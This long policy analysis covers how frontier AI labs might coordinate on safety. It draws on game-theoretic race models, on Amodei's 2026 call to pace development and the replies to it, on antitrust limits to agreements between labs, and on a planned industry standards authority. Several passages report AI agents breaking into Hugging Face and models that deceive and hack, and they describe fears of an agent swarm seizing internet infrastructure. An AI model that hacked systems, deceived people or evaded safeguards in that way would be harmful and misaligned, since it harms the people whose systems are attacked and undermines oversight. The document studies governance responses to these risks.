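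In the second version, the lone holdout gets only 2, perhaps because an accident at one lab would hurt the whole industry or because a regulator would fine the holdout. A now wants to do whatever B does. If A thinks B will adopt with probability *p*, adopting is worth 3*p* on average and holding out is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Adopting is at least as good as holding out if A thinks B is at least 50% likely to adopt. At 40%, adopting is worth 1.2 and holding out 1.4. So two labs that both want the standard can still fail to adopt it because each doubts that the other will.

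A penalty of 2 for a lone holdout is enough to turn the first version into the second. A law that imposes the same penalty on every holdout, even when its rival also holds out, has a stronger effect. A then gets 3 for adopting and 2 for holding out if B adopts, and 0 for adopting and −1 for holding out if B holds out, so A should adopt without needing to guess what B will do. This is a good argument for preferring a law to a pledge.

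Penalties only work if somebody notices the breach. If a regulator catches one holdout in four, a penalty of 2 lowers a lone holdout's expected payoff by only 0.5, to 3.5, and the labs face the prisoner's dilemma again.

Verification can also help even without penalties, because it lets labs make conditional offers. If each lab promises to keep to the standard as long as it can see the other doing so, the realistic choice is between payoffs of 3 each and 1 each. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, quotes one market-leading AI company as saying it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is weaker than a promise, but it is the kind of conditional offer that suits this problem.

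### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses how careful to be. Real labs can also adopt only part of a standard or do the tests badly.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

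In a Nash equilibrium, no team would gain by changing only its own choice. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, the equilibrium is for every team to choose *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or total safety if that comes to 1 or more. A team that cuts its precautions slightly becomes more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. With many teams, those cases are rare for each team, so it has less to lose by cutting.

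If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the leader's margin over the second team matters. The leader's safety level is that margin divided by *e*, the level of enmity between teams. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a margin of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and it has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

The authors' formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2, so that capability can vary twice as much as safety:

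| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Having fewer teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors, so having more teams can make the race safer.

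More surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when teams lack information about capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI published in November 2026 how well its models had learned to predict text in successive rounds of training, asked other labs to do the same, and suggested using the figures to pace development. Without an agreed limit, labs would mainly learn from such figures how close their rivals are. It would be safer to give the figures to an evaluator who reported only whether each lab had kept to the limit. The model's result concerns information about capabilities, so it doesn't count against publishing a lab's precautions.

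The percentages are not forecasts, and several of the assumptions behind them look doubtful for today's labs:

- **One winner.** In the model the race ends when one team finishes. Real labs keep releasing competing models, and a lab that comes second in one round can still sell its product.
- **Only the winner can cause a disaster.** The model that broke into Hugging Face was still unreleased and under test. If any lab can cause a disaster at any time, a careful leader protects people less than the model implies.
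- **Safety always costs speed.** Some precautions pay for themselves, since few customers want an agent that hacks other companies.
- **Everyone agrees on the odds.** Each team knows exactly how much risk a given cut in safety adds. The labs and their critics disagree about little else so strongly.
- **No agreements.** The teams can't make a deal or punish anyone who breaks one. The authors do suggest agreements as a way out, along with merging teams and building trust.

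### Five conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked what would make such agreements more likely. They say a company "cooperates" if it keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level, even while competing on everything else. They name five conditions that help, and each corresponds to a number in the second version of the two-lab example.

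| Condition | Number in the example | Change that would cut the trust needed from 50% to 33% |
|---|---|---|
| High trust: each lab expects the other to cooperate | *p* | None (this is the trust itself) |
| Shared upside: both gain a lot if both cooperate | 3 | Raise it to 4 |
| Low exposure: a lab that cooperates alone loses little | 0 | Raise it to 0.5 |
| Low advantage: a lab that defects alone gains little | 2 | Lower it to 1 |
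| Shared downside: everyone suffers if nobody cooperates | 1 | Lower it to 0.5 |

With these numbers, each point used to reduce a lone adopter's losses encourages adoption twice as much as a point added to the reward for joint adoption. A lab that thinks its rival has only a one-in-three chance of adopting expects to be alone two times in three, so it gives that outcome more weight. A government could reduce a lone adopter's losses by buying only from labs that adopt the standard. The clauses that let a lab relax its safeguards if a rival does also reduce these losses, but they give the rival less reason to trust the lab.

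Askell and colleagues also explain why drug companies don't race to skip safety tests, even though they too benefit from being first to market. Regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the company that sells them. In 2019 these pressures were weaker for AI companies, partly because customers could not judge how safe a complex model was and much of the harm could fall on people who had never bought one.

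Their argument assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, which they admit may not exist, because a follower can copy the leader's research and wait until the rules are clearer. They also treat companies as caring only about profit, though they don't believe this is true, and warn that the assumption could become self-fulfilling.

The pace of progress also affects whether labs keep their agreements. A lab that expects to deal with the same rivals for decades has a reason to keep its word, because they can retaliate later if it cheats. If AI advances very fast, the labs may be closer to playing a single round, with less chance of later retaliation, which makes cheating more tempting. By 2026, several lab leaders thought progress was becoming that fast.

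### Amodei's essay and the replies

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face break-in by a swarm of AI agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

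He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. Today's models can deceive and hack, so researchers can study those problems directly. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

His plan had three steps, none of which would halt training. First, all frontier labs would admit embedded evaluators. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Governments would help where the law was an obstacle, including by granting an antitrust waiver. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

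Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". A day later he said OpenAI saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* He wanted shared standards for misalignment, monitoring and safety. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said Amodei's essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that details remained to be worked out. He connected it to DeepMind's own call for an industry standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*.

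Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also has a business interest in Anthropic, a major customer for his data centres, according to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

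These men were agreeing to different things. Musk's version wouldn't address Amodei's first worry, recursive self-improvement, because that happens inside a lab and doesn't require a release. Altman's shared standards could make labs more careful without slowing them down. Their replies are good evidence that the labs would accept some common rules, but weak evidence that they would accept a limit on their speed. Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang later signed the White House accord, and Aidan Gomez's company, Cohere, backed the Paris Call, but neither pledge's published duties limit the pace of development.

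Amodei's follow-up of 30 November put more weight on law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

- risk assessments before a lab trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release;
- tests and audits by a government agency or an approved third party, with official power to stop a model that poses an unacceptable risk;
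- embedded evaluators;
- a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve its successors;
- safety and security requirements that rise with a model's capability.

He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in many areas. A lab that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

Anthropic has acted a little like the lone adopter in the example. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the company's six-week training delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Freedom Bunker adds that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse, while Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google may well have planned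 those releases long before, so they don't show that it took advantage of Anthropic's caution, but they do show why a careful lab might fear that its rivals will keep releasing models while it holds back.

Under the first version of the example, Anthropic should not have delayed at all. Since it did, either it gains something from the extra security, such as a lower risk of weight theft, or it isn't acting only for profit. In both cases, its payoffs favor cooperation more than those in a prisoner's dilemma do.

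### Pressure from inside the labs

Staff can also change a lab's incentives. In July 2026, senior people at competing labs signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They included OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Google DeepMind chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Amodei also signed, and two months later he used the phrase for his essay.

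Many of the letter's signatories were executives, so it is better evidence of a worry shared by research leaders at rival labs than of a revolt against management. A lab's leaders may find it easier to trust a competitor whose chief scientist has signed the same text. Signing requires little sacrifice, however. Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, gave up more when he left Anthropic in September, saying that AI companies put competition ahead of safety.

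If enough researchers refused to work for a lab that rejected a standard, the lab would lose more than it gained by holding out. But researchers would need to know which labs were holding out, and they can't learn that from a public endorsement.

### Obstacles that verification could remove

The easiest obstacle to remove is the fear that a rival will sign and then cheat. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. They can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a lab follows the practices it claims to, he writes in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. For example, an evaluator with access to a lab's records could confirm that nobody had used a new model for capability research during a 60-day wait. It would be much harder to confirm that a lab had taken "adequate time" over safety,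 so verification depends on the choice of rule as much as on the evaluator's access.

Verification could also correct mistaken fears. A lab might cut its testing because it wrongly believes a rival already has. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting such misconceptions, and an evaluator could do this without revealing either lab's research.

Verification is less certain to help with foreign rivals. Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed each new generation by the full 90 days while Chinese labs carried on, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations. Inspectors in Chinese labs could in principle make the wait safe for both sides, but Amodei accepts that checking compliance there would be difficult.

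Some of the distrust would remain even if neither side could cheat. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China and stop Chinese companies from copying American models, while seeking China's cooperation. China's *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called his proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that wants to win the race would not slow down just because an inspector confirmed that the other side had.

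### Disagreements that would remain

People who disagree about the size of the risk assign different values to the outcomes in the game. If a lab thinks serious harm is unlikely, it might value a world with no standard at 3.5 instead of 1. It would then prefer that nobody adopted the standard, and proof that its rivals were complying wouldn't change its mind. Amodei also has critics who think the danger is greater than he does. Congressman Greg Casar, for example, wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. More evidence about what models can do might narrow this disagreement, but evidence about whether labs comply would not.

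Open-weight models raise a question of values as well as risk. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor the copies or switch them all off, so a standard that required either would in effect forbid open release of frontier models. A lab that sells access to a closed model would give up nothing, but one whose business depends on open models might have to change what it sells. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent evaluators but insisted that open and closed models must both be able to thrive, and that "a handful of entities" must not control AI.

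Critics question who will write the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, worries instead that Amodei's plan gives too much power to officials when nobody has done anything to make them trustworthy. An auditor could check compliance with either side's preferred rules, but that wouldn't help decide which rules to adopt.

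### The charge that large labs are forming a cartel

A cartel is a group of companies that agree to compete less, usually to keep prices high. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* (The American Conservative) argues that Amodei's proposals would create one, because only rich, established companies could afford to comply. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, Washington Monthly, 2026) calls the labs' request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse".

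The cost argument is serious because compliance would take a larger share of a smaller lab's revenue. If it cost $20 million a year, a lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a challenger with $100 million would spend 20%. Amodei can reply that his principles apply only near the frontier, and Lawfare reports that he has repeatedly said rules should spare smaller companies. That protects a start-up that builds an app, but a challenger would face the full cost just as it became good enough to threaten the leaders. A public fund for testing would solve much of this problem.

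The American Conservative also points to personal and financial ties. METR gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. The magazine puts Anthropic's payments to Accenture at $1 billion over five years. These ties are good reasons to want evaluators with fewer connections to Anthropic, but they are poor evidence of a cartel, since a friendly evaluator would make Anthropic look safe without keeping any competitor out of the market.

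Whether an agreement between labs amounts to a cartel depends on what it restricts. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a collective action problem for companies, but customers benefit when companies fail to solve it. Pollution has the same structure, except that the public gains if companies cooperate. An agreement to run the same biological weapons tests is like an agreement to pollute less. An agreement to wait 90 days between model generations is harder to classify, because it gives safety researchers time but also protects the leading lab from being overtaken. The cartel charge is therefore much stronger against limits on speed than against common tests or incident reports. The charge against limits on speed would be weaker if the labs that signed had no say in how long the wait lasted, and Amodei's proposal does leave extensions to a government agency.

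## How competition law limits agreements between labs

Labs that agree on common tests or a slower pace must follow competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court applies the section only to unreasonable restraints.

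Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal in themselves, or "per se". These are mainly agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up a market or restrict output. A plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement exists, and the companies can't defend it by pointing to its benefits.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can then try to show that a less restrictive agreement would have had the same benefit. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, says the choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason is decisive for any agreement to slow AI down.

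Standard-setting usually falls under the rule of reason. A standard limits what companies make, but it can also help customers compare products. If five labs publish results from the same hacking test, a bank can use them to compare the labs' models, which it can't do when each lab uses its own test.

An agreement doesn't have to be in writing. A court can infer one from meetings and messages followed by matching conduct. Companies that simply copy a rival's public decisions haven't made an agreement, so labs were free to follow Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks.

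### Two Supreme Court cases on safety standards

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

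Labs would be making much the same argument if they agreed to slow down because racing makes them careless. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks courts are unlikely to accept it. He allows that they might be more lenient about AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not the labs' customers. A shared safety test is easier to defend, since labs can argue that it helps customers choose a safer model and so encourages labs to compete on safety.

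*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned how a standards body reached a decision. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many American governments adopt as law. In 1980 its members were due to vote on whether to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel pipes for wiring, joined other steel companies in recruiting 230 people to join the association and vote no. Group leaders directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and the steel side won 394 to 390.

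A maker of plastic pipes sued Allied Tube over its campaign to keep plastic pipes out of a private association's electrical code, and won. Allied Tube argued that the campaign was a form of lobbying, which antitrust law protects, because governments routinely adopted the code. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial interest in the code. But it accepted that private safety standards can help competition if they are based on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps interested members from biasing the result.

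If six labs that sell only closed models voted for a standard requiring developers to be able to switch off every copy of a model, they would look much like the steel companies, because developers of open-weight models can't comply. The labs would have a stronger position if independent experts had proposed the rule and open-weight developers had been able to vote on it.

### Protection for standards bodies, and its limits

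In 2004, Congress extended the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law on joint research, to give formal standards bodies some antitrust protection. Courts must judge these bodies' standards work by the rule of reason. A standards body that has notified the government of its work owes successful antitrust plaintiffs only their actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount.

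To qualify, a body needs open participation, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals procedure and consensus. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are all large AI companies, would probably struggle to show a balance of interests. The law protects a qualifying body but not the companies that take part in it, so a lab that packed a vote could still owe triple damages.

The same act protects joint research ventures, which could help labs that want to develop safeguards together. But it excludes most agreements that restrict what a member researches on its own, so it would not protect a joint limit on training.

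Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union explicitly lists agreements that "limit or control" technical development among those it prohibits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. A common AI standard therefore carries much less legal risk if it sets a minimum that labs may exceed than if it sets a maximum.

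Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally raises no concern if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. An agreement that does restrict competition can still be lawful if it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. Labs relying on this exception would have to prove all four points.

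### Five agreements, from safest to riskiest

| Agreement | Safer if | Riskier if |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a vulnerability | Labs exchange only technical details | The warning includes release plans or commercial strategy |
| Adopting a common test | Any lab can help to design it, and each decides what to do about its own score | Leading labs choose a test that a rival type of product can't pass |
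| Requiring an outside audit | Small labs can afford it, and auditors keep each lab's secrets | Members refuse to deal with labs that have had no audit |
| Delaying a release together | Each lab decides for itself, or a regulator orders the delay | Labs promise one another to wait and penalise any that don't |
| Capping training together | A law sets the cap | The labs set it, with no end date and no link to a specific danger |

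Sharing a vulnerability has the clearest official support. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the agencies distinguished this from sharing sensitive information about prices, output, customers or strategy. The Frontier Model Forum designed its information-sharing agreement with the same limits in mind. A lab can warn its rivals that a certain prompt gets past its filters, but if it adds that it will postpone its next model by six weeks as a result, it gives them commercially valuable information that they don't need to fix their own filters.

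A common test poses a greater risk to competition when labs must pass it before selling a model. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. The danger is smaller if each lab can decide for itself how to respond to a poor result.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's models, according to Fladgate. It would cover only models already on sale, and each company would promise not to keep the other's data. These are sensible precautions. Elon Musk's suggestion that labs test one another's models before release is riskier, because the testers would learn what a competitor was about to sell. An independent tester could run the same tests without giving competitors that information.

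An outside audit costs money but does not limit what a lab may sell afterwards. The main risk is in how labs treat developers that refuse to be audited. Several signatories of safety pledges also supply other AI companies, including Nvidia with chips and Microsoft with computing power. If they agreed with the labs not to supply any developer without an approved audit, that would be a group boycott, which courts sometimes treat as illegal in itself. The White House accord carries little of this risk because each company chooses its own auditor and nobody has promised to cut off companies without one.

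**Delaying a release** restricts output, at least for a time. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI set out the best-known scheme for coordinating delays in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under it, labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and other labs pause work on similar models until they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety conditions. Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on what the labs promise.

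- If each lab decides for itself under public pressure, there is little risk, because section 1 requires an agreement.
- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work.
- If the labs sign a pausing agreement with one another, a court might treat it as a plain restriction of output and refuse to hear any justification.

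A pause needs firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties to be effective, but all of these are evidence of an agreement. If two labs agreed to hold back a product for 60 days, and business customers later proved that this cost them $200 million, the labs would owe three times that, or $600 million, and the customers could collect all of it from either lab. Such losses would be hard to prove, but a lab's lawyers would still worry about years of litigation.

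Publicly offering to pause if others do the same is legally riskier than simply pausing. The FTC has treated invitations to collude as unlawful even when no rival accepted, including one that the coupon publisher Valassis made on a call with investors. Those cases concerned prices, so it is unclear whether the FTC would apply the same reasoning to Anthropic's statement that it would expect to join a verified slowdown.

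**Capping training** is the riskiest of the five. Holland & Knight note that Amodei's ideas for coordination included limits on computing power, how labs structure training, and the use of AI to improve AI. A cap stops research before anyone knows whether the resulting model would be dangerous, so it is harder to justify than a delay after a failed test. A cap also protects the leading labs from being overtaken.

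The Justice Department has acted against joint limits on research before. In 1969 it sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled. An agreement between labs not to develop something would still be an agreement between competitors, even though the labs could point out that they were restraining a dangerous technology rather than a protective one.

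### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

The labs already had little official guidance when they began to discuss a slowdown. The outgoing Biden administration had withdrawn the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint inquiry into new ones in February 2026. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the department's antitrust division, said in April that it was watching collaboration between AI companies but was open to "creative solutions".

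In his September essay, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging". He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express).

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded on 15 September without naming Anthropic, and stressed that he was giving a personal opinion. He said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at once, because regulation would make it harder for new competitors to enter the market. This criticism fits Amodei, who wants both, but it is much weaker against labs that want a common test without regulation or an exemption.

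The Justice Department was more welcoming in tone but did not offer an exemption either. Stanley Woodward, who now heads its antitrust division, said two days later that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. The administration was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity statement to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Bloomberg report in Spanish. Woodward also said that no company had contacted his office, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad" exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Both accounts could be true if the companies went to other agencies or contacted the department later.

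Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, also said that companies don't need an exemption for legitimate collaboration on safety and security, because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, took a similar view. He said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and he reportedly thought the three companies did not need a waiver to discuss it. He cited airlines as an industry whose members help one another with safety.

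Amodei and Lehane may both be right, because they seem to have had different agreements in mind. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller (2026) interprets Amodei's request as one for an antitrust waiver covering talks about joint limits on the pace of development. Labs probably don't need a waiver to share information about vulnerabilities or design tests together, but they would be unwise to negotiate a joint delay without one.

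By mid-November, antitrust specialists were still asking for official guidance. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, an American business lobby, collected the views of unnamed experts, most of whom opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that if agencies weighed safety against competition, they would go on to weigh other political aims too. The Chamber selected these experts rather than surveying the profession, but their views are close to those of Woodward and Kanter.

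By the end of November, Amodei was describing coordination on pace as a job for governments and industry together, no longer mainly for companies. He may have changed the emphasis as much for political reasons as for legal ones, but a legal duty would avoid most of the antitrust problem.

### Remedies

The quickest remedy is a business review letter. Companies describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the agreement. This would suit a common test or an audit rule, because the labs could submit the actual text. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions, though labs may hesitate to explain their plans to an agency that is investigating them over consumer protection.

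A business review letter from the US Justice Department describes only the department's intentions at the time. In 2015 the engineering association IEEE received a favourable letter about its patent policy. In 2020, under a different administration, the department wrote that the letter had not been an endorsement. A letter also doesn't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. General guidance has the same limits, although Mondaq notes that courts may find it persuasive.

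Congress could pass a **statute** that exempts certain agreements from antitrust law, or one that requires labs to stop when a model crosses a stated threshold. Felstead considers the requirement the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but also the least likely in the near term. A requirement is also better than an exemption because it would bind labs that refuse to cooperate. Labs can lobby for such a law together, even if it would hurt their rivals, because antitrust law protects joint requests to government.

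A **government convener** offers less protection than labs might expect. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support prices. The companies argued that federal officials had known about the scheme, but the Court held that even the officials' approval would not have made it lawful without authority from Congress. By the same reasoning, the president's signature on the White House accord would not protect its signatories if they later agreed to restrict output.

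The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies if the president finds a possible direct threat to national defence. A company that follows such an agreement has a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. An agreement to delay dangerous models might fit the act, but President Trump would have to find that the threat exists. In September he dismissed fears about AI risks as "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*.

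## Plans for a standards authority run by the labs

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint body to write safety standards for frontier models, without waiting for a statute or an antitrust exemption. OpenAI has confirmed that the work is under way, but nearly all the other details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news outlet. The original idea was for a stronger body, a regulator that industry would pay for and the federal government would supervise.

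### Hassabis's proposal

In June 2026 the three labs each published a plan for federal AI governance. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), Google based its plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued for the plan in an essay published on 14 July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

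Demis Hassabis had spent months briefing rival labs, European officials and the Trump administration, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), and hoped the proposed watchdog would be working before the end of the year. The timing helped him because Anthropic and OpenAI both had reason to prefer a fixed procedure. Anthropic had just spent two and a half weeks negotiating an end to the government's suspension of Claude Fable 5. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

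Hassabis proposed one that would work roughly like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores high enough counts as "frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are public. Weaker models are exempt.
2. A lab voluntarily hands over a frontier-class model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is at stake.
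4. The body replaces outdated tests, perhaps every quarter. In time it writes secret tests of its own, so that labs cannot train their models to pass.
5. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough. Industry would provide most of the money. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board.

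Everything before the fifth step is voluntary. Hassabis gave no date for that step and did not say who would judge whether the tests were ready. Yoshua Bengio said he understood the pragmatic case for starting this way but wanted a clear roadmap to a mandatory system (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). Without a roadmap, a lab that did not want compulsory tests could keep finding fault with the voluntary ones.

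Hassabis's proposal drew support from people who seldom agree. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and David Sacks, who generally opposes AI regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts the plan with Dario Amodei's preference for stronger oversight by a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model from its first day.

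### How the government dropped out

For a few weeks the White House seemed likely to create the body itself. A Bloomberg report in Claims Journal (2026) cited unnamed sources saying that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises FINRA. Trump's chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it.

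Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, two people who had seen a draft told The Information (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported that progress had stopped by 28 August. 李 blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, while *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order lacked support inside the administration. Both may be right, since criticism from two prominent executives would have made it easier for sceptical officials to object.

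The White House reportedly told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved. The labs had already begun talks, which The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates to before Amodei's essay of 12 September. Three days after the essay, OpenAI confirmed the work on a standards body and said the idea came from Hassabis. On 24 September, The Information reported the body's name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the decision to proceed without government oversight.

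That decision left the labs with Hassabis's industry body but, at least for now, without the public agency that was supposed to oversee it and could have made the proposal binding.

### What the authority would do

李 gives the fullest account of the functions in The Information's report. Each would fill a gap in the arrangements that labs already have.

| Reported function | What happens now |
|---|---|
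| Support outside testing of models before release | Each lab picks its evaluators and negotiates their access |
| Set rules for reporting safety and security incidents | Laws in several places set different deadlines; labs warn one another privately through the Frontier Model Forum |
| Specify how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments | Each lab interprets its own promises |
| Certify auditors and auditing firms | The White House accord requires an outside auditor or evaluator but sets no qualifications |

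The third function may be the most useful. If several labs have promised "independent testing", the authority could define how many days it takes, which version of the model the testers get and what they may publish. A breach would then be much easier to recognise, even if nobody could punish it.

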